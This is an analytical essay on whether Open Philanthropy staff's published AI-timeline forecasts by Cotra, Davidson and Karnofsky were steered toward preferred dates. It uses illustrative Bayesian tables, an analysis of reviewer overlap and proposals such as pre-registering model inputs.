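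The compromise theory is hard to test because it can explain almost any forecast. If Cotra had published 2035, a critic could have said that she gave more weight to her friends, and if 2080, to the academics. A fair test would require knowing in advance whose approval mattered and by how much. Her drafts from 2019 and 2020 would be more useful, particularly if they showed whether she had changed one input to cancel the effect of another.

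## What modest estimates can and cannot show about bias

Open Philanthropy's staff published six main estimates between 2016 and 2023. The last column of the table shows which way each author's judgment calls moved the date overall, as far as a reader can tell from the published reasoning.

| Estimate | Target event | Chance by 2036 | Median date | Net direction of discretionary choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
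| Karnofsky, 2016 | Transformative AI | At least 10% | None given | Unknown, since he published no model |
| Cotra, 2020 | A developer can afford to train a model that would make the economy grow ten times faster | About 15% | About 2050 | Mixed, leaning later |
| Davidson, 2021 | AGI, at no more than human cost | 8% | After 2100, if ever | Later than Laplace's rule, earlier than his own simplest version |
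| Karnofsky, 2021 | Transformative AI, chiefly AI that automates scientific progress | More than 10% | About 2060 | Later |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI, probably by way of automated AI research | 35% | 2040 | Earlier |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI able to do all cognitive tasks | – | 2043 | Mixed |

The six rows describe different events. Epoch AI suggests treating Cotra's 2020 date as a soft upper limit on the arrival of transformative AI, because training one giant model is an unusually brute-force method and developers may find a cheaper one first. In 2021 Karnofsky was thinking mainly of AI that could do everything people do to speed up science and technology. He noted that his sources had forecast something at least that capable, so their probabilities should be slightly too low for his purpose, but he didn't think this mattered much. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* replied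 that he should have explained why, since the easier milestone might come much sooner. The gap between Davidson's 8% and Karnofsky's 10% could therefore come from the definitions alone.

Cotra's odds of success by 2036 are only about twice Davidson's, but her odds by 2100 are about fourteen times his. A suspicious reader will notice that two very different methods gave close odds for 2036, the date that mattered to the funder.

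The two estimates could easily be this close by chance, because both authors allowed for a wide range of answers. According to the red-teaming essay, Cotra thought anything from about 2% to 45% by 2036 could be defensible, with a best guess of 18%. Davidson's range was 1% to 18%. If each best guess had been picked at random from its author's range on a log-odds scale, the two would have been at least as close as 15% and 8% about three times in ten.

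Cotra's range is also evidence against the charge that she tailored her forecast towards very short timelines. In 2020, the earliest median she considered plausible was about 2040, twenty years away, and the latest was about 2090. If she had wanted readers to expect AI within a decade, she would at least have extended the range to include that view. But her best guess of 2050 was ten years from the early end and forty from the late end, so it was not a cautious choice by her own standards.

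### How much a late date counts against steering

Steering here means making choices to reach a result the author already wants. A forecaster could steer towards very short timelines, the funder's existing view, or a date that outsiders would find respectable. An illustrative calculation shows how a modest result affects each suspicion.

Suppose a reader gives a 25% probability to each of the three kinds of steering and 25% to no steering. The reader then judges how likely estimates as modest as those of 2020 and 2021 would be in each case. All these numbers are invented.

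| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of estimates this modest | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered towards very short timelines | 25% | 0.1 | 5% |
| Steered towards the funder's earlier view | 25% | 0.7 | 35% |
| Steered towards a respectable date | 25% | 0.7 | 35% |
| Not steered | 25% | 0.5 | 25% |

Because the starting probabilities are equal, each final probability is the number in the third column divided by the column's total, 2.0. The first hypothesis gets a low number because its supporters have to explain why the authors missed their target by decades. The next two get high numbers because Karnofsky's stated view was modest and respectable dates in 2020 were distant. The hypothesis of honest work gets 0.5 because such work might have produced much earlier dates.

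The reader now has little reason to believe in tailoring but still thinks it 75% likely that somebody steered the result, though in a different direction from the one first suspected.

This depends heavily on the number for honest work. If *q* is the chance that unsteered authors would produce estimates this modest, the final probability that nobody steered is

*q* / (*q* + 1.5).

The probability of honesty is 17% if *q* is 0.3, 35% if *q* is 0.8, and only 40% even if *q* is 1. The modest estimates make honesty more likely only if *q* is above one half. To judge whether it is, a reader needs an opinion about which dates the evidence available in 2020 supported, which is the question the reports were supposed to answer.

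The starting probabilities matter too. Someone who starts with 70% on tailoring and 10% on each of the other hypotheses ends up, after seeing the modest estimates, with 27% on tailoring and 19% on no steering, which has almost doubled. So the modest estimates help Open Philanthropy most with critics who made the crudest accusation.

An earlier study also gives some reason to doubt that accusation. In 2016, four years before Cotra's report, Muehlhauser wrote in a study for the funder that he could "confidently predict" that AI able to do most human jobs would not arrive within ten years. So at least one employee who had studied the question had publicly rejected very short timelines.

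The direction of the authors' choices is weak evidence for the same reason. In a passage that a commenter reprinted under Yudkowsky's post, Cotra assumed the slowest algorithmic progress for the anchors that mattered most before 2036. The required computation halved every three and a half years for the lifetime anchor and every three years for the short horizon, but every two years for the long horizon and evolution. An author trying to raise the near-term probability would hardly have chosen these rates, but one worried about looking foolish might have, as might an honest one who thought the routes needing the least computation had the least room for improvement.

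The complaints that Astral Codex Ten considers bad include the claims that forecasters push AGI back to a time when nobody can check the prediction, and that they pull it forward so that they can hope to live forever. Together, these motives could explain both late and early dates, so no published date can be evidence against both accusations.

### Two reports from one small circle

The calculation above treats the two main reports as a single piece of evidence. If they were independent, and the numbers in the third column applied to each separately, the second report would cut the probability of tailoring from 5% to below 1%.

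But the reports were far from independent. In his acknowledgements, Davidson thanks Nick Beckstead, then at Open Philanthropy, for prompting the investigation and guiding it throughout. Cotra, Carlsmith, Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Roodman, who wrote most of the funder's other research on the subject, gave him comments. Carl Shulman reviewed an earlier draft in depth, and Cotra later credited discussions with Shulman when she shortened her own timelines.

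The overlap extends to evidence from outside the organisation. Katja Grace, who also commented on Davidson's report, led the survey of AI researchers that Karnofsky compared with the two reports in 2021. In 2016, Muehlhauser relied heavily on work by Grace and Paul Christiano at AI Impacts, and Christiano later advised Cotra. People in this circle designed and interpreted much of the evidence, although the researchers who answered Grace's survey were not part of it.

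Cotra's reviewers were also closer to the subject than Davidson's. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* names six of them, four of whom had ties to AI safety by 2022. Rohin Shah worked on DeepMind's safety team, Sam Bowman was visiting the AI company Anthropic, Jennifer Lin was at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Marius Hobbhahn had a grant for safety research. The other two were Roger Grosse, a machine-learning professor in Toronto, and Julian Michael, a doctoral student in Seattle. The essay finds the reviewers credible but does not examine what they wrote.

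A standard formula gives an idea of how little a second, overlapping report may add. If two estimates each have a typical error of *σ*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the typical error of their average is

*σ* × √((1 + *ρ*)/2).

Averaging two reports reduces the error by 29% if their errors are uncorrelated, but by only 5% if the correlation is 0.8. Nobody has measured the correlation between Cotra's errors and Davidson's. The red-teaming essay nevertheless combined the two reports and Grace's survey into one forecast with a formula that is correct only for independent errors, so it understated the uncertainty.

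Open Philanthropy's best defence is that its authors disagreed so much. Colleagues who coordinated their results or shared all their assumptions would be unlikely to publish forecasts as far apart as 78% and 20% for the end of the century. Karnofsky put the two forecasts in the same table, so any reader could see the difference.

Davidson borrowed from Cotra mainly in the version of his forecast that counts computation. Without that version, and with his other weights kept in proportion, his central estimate for 2036 falls from 8% to about 5%. This more independent estimate is lower, so Cotra's influence can't explain why Davidson's figure was low, though it does help explain why his figure was close to hers.

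### Modest by whose standards?

An 8% or 15% chance by 2036 seemed low to people who expected AI within a decade. Toby Ord recorded the forecasts of eight Oxford researchers in 2017, and their median date was 2034. Many other people would have found 8% high. In Yudkowsky's thread, the researcher who had worked at CHAI recalled that between 2016 and 2020 the "vast, vast majority" of people thought AGI was far away. The researcher inferred this mostly from how people behaved.

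AI researchers were an exception. In the 2016 survey by Grace and her colleagues, researchers estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Karnofsky took their answers to imply about a 20% chance by 2036 and 50% by 2060. Open Philanthropy's reports therefore gave lower near-term probabilities than the researchers did, even though the survey's milestone was at least as hard as Cotra's or Davidson's. However, researchers gave much later dates when the question was worded differently, and the reports' timelines look short by comparison.

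A forecast can also come to look early or late because the forecasts it is compared with have changed. On 7 September 2021, when Karnofsky published his median of 2060, the median forecast for AGI on the prediction website Metaculus was 2055. By 29 May 2022 it was 2040, according to the red-teaming essay. Cotra's published forecast was still 2050 on both dates, as she did not publish her revision until August 2022. It was therefore five years earlier than the Metaculus median in September and ten years later than it by May.

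None of these groups is a neutral standard. Karnofsky objected to relying on AI researchers alone, which he compared to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. They know part of the subject, but forecasting when a technology will arrive is a different skill from building it. Published forecasts from individuals are no better. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of those Grace had collected came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Grace worried that people who expect AI soon are more likely to enter the field, and that predictions that it will arrive soon are more likely to get published.

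The choice of comparison hardly matters for the charge of tailoring, since the medians in both main reports are well over ten years away. It matters more for the charge of selection. Estimates below those of AI researchers are some evidence against that charge, because a group selected for enthusiasm about early AI should have produced higher ones. A critic can reply that the researchers were enthusiasts too. If so, the survey can't show that Open Philanthropy was unbiased, but the critic can no longer claim that its staff were unusually biased for people who thought about AI.

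### A small probability can still justify a large programme

Even a median of 2100 would not answer the guarantee claim, which turns on the lowest near-term probability that reasonable inputs can give.

Davidson's cautious estimate of 1% is easy to reconstruct. He puts half the weight on counting calendar years, which gives 1.5% by 2036 when the first-trial probability is 1/1000. He puts another 30% on counting researcher-years, which gives about 2%, and the last 20% on AGI being impossible. The total is

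0.5 × 1.5% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.2 × 0% ≈ 1.3%,

before a slight adjustment for past failures. With calendar years as trials, his lowest defensible first-trial probability, 1/3000, gives 0.5%. Cotra, for her part, accepted that 2% might be defensible. Both frameworks can therefore give answers well below Karnofsky's 10%.

So the mathematics guarantees nothing. A critic can still say that the funder would have carried on at 1%. Whether that would have been reasonable depends on how much better than the alternatives the grants looked at 10%. Suppose a grant does good only if AI arrives by 2036 and, at a 10% chance, is worth *k* times as much as the best use of the money elsewhere. At a lower chance *p*, the grant is still the better choice only if

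*k* > 10% / *p*.

| Chance of AI by 2036 | How much better the grant must have looked at 10% |
|---|---|
| 8% | 1.25 times |
| 2% | 5 times |
| 1% | 10 times |
| 0.5% | 20 times |

Davidson's central estimate would have changed the decision only for grants that were barely worth making. His cautious estimate would have ruled out any grant that had looked less than ten times better than the alternatives. Karnofsky published no value for *k*, though his view of the stakes suggests a high one. If any floor protected the programme, it came from his judgment of the stakes and of what counted as plausible.

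This version of the charge also weakens the others. If the programme would have gone ahead at 1%, the staff had little financial reason to raise the estimate from 1% to 10%, so the critic needs to suggest another motive. One possible motive is persuasion, since an estimate of 10% by 2036 is more likely than one of 1% to persuade a student choosing a career or a donor who cares less about the distant future.

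### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Muehlhauser complained in 2016 that almost no forecaster explained enough for a critic to name the input they disagreed about. Cotra and Davidson solved that problem by publishing their inputs, but readers can't tell from the inputs alone how the two arrived at them. To judge whether Cotra and Davidson fitted their models to a belief, readers need evidence about how they worked.

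Registering parameters in advance would make bias easier to detect. An author would deposit a dated copy of every input before running the model, then log each later change with a reason. Honest authors also correct mistakes in their inputs, but their corrections should not nearly all favour one answer. If each of ten independent corrections were equally likely to move the result towards or away from the funder's published figure, the chance that at least nine would move it closer is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%.

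Davidson let the plausibility of the result constrain some of his inputs. He could still have recorded his first choices for those inputs, so that readers would know how far his adjustments moved the answer and in which direction.

For existing reports, dated drafts are the best substitute. At least one exists for Cotra's report, because Roodman reviewed it in April 2020, five months before she released the report. If that draft had a median of 2035 and the date moved later as colleagues commented on how it would look, that would support Yudkowsky's theory of respectability. If several inputs changed a lot but the median stayed at 2050, that would suggest she fitted the inputs to the date, whatever her reason. A draft could also clear her, for example by showing that she chose the slower rate of algorithmic progress before she knew what date it would give.

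A dated draft would also settle a smaller question, whether Davidson's 2023 report was essentially finished well before ChatGPT came out. An engineer who worked on the report recalled in Yudkowsky's thread that it was.

Readers can't learn about unpublished projects from drafts of published reports. A funder could mislead the public by commissioning six studies and releasing only the two it likes, even without altering a number in either. Outsiders can't easily check for this. One commenter in the same thread searched Open Philanthropy's grants for its funding of the forecasts that Jacob Steinhardt commissioned, and found no match. Steinhardt guessed that the payment went directly to the forecasting company. A useful disclosure would therefore list every timelines project that the staff started or paid for, including abandoned ones, with dates and any results.

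The most informative test would give the same model to authors with opposed expectations. In 2016 Muehlhauser proposed something similar, a Delphi exercise in which participants answer separately, see one another's reasoning and then revise their answers. Some participants would have been people who had studied the question for years at places such as the Future of Humanity Institute and Yudkowsky's MIRI. The others would have been AI scientists who had given very different answers in surveys but had not made a career of the subject.

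Each participant would write down a median date, then choose the inputs to a model like Cotra's without seeing the resulting date. Suppose one participant expects AI in 2035 and another in 2075. If their inputs give 2045 and 2055, the model has reduced a forty-year disagreement to ten years, and much of the answer comes from something other than their prior beliefs. If the inputs give 2037 and 2073, the disagreement has hardly shrunk, and the model's date mostly reflects what the person using it already believed.

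The dates that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Alexander got from Cotra's model cannot replace such a test, because the three forecasters did not first record what they expected under agreed rules, and they could see the date change as they adjusted the inputs.
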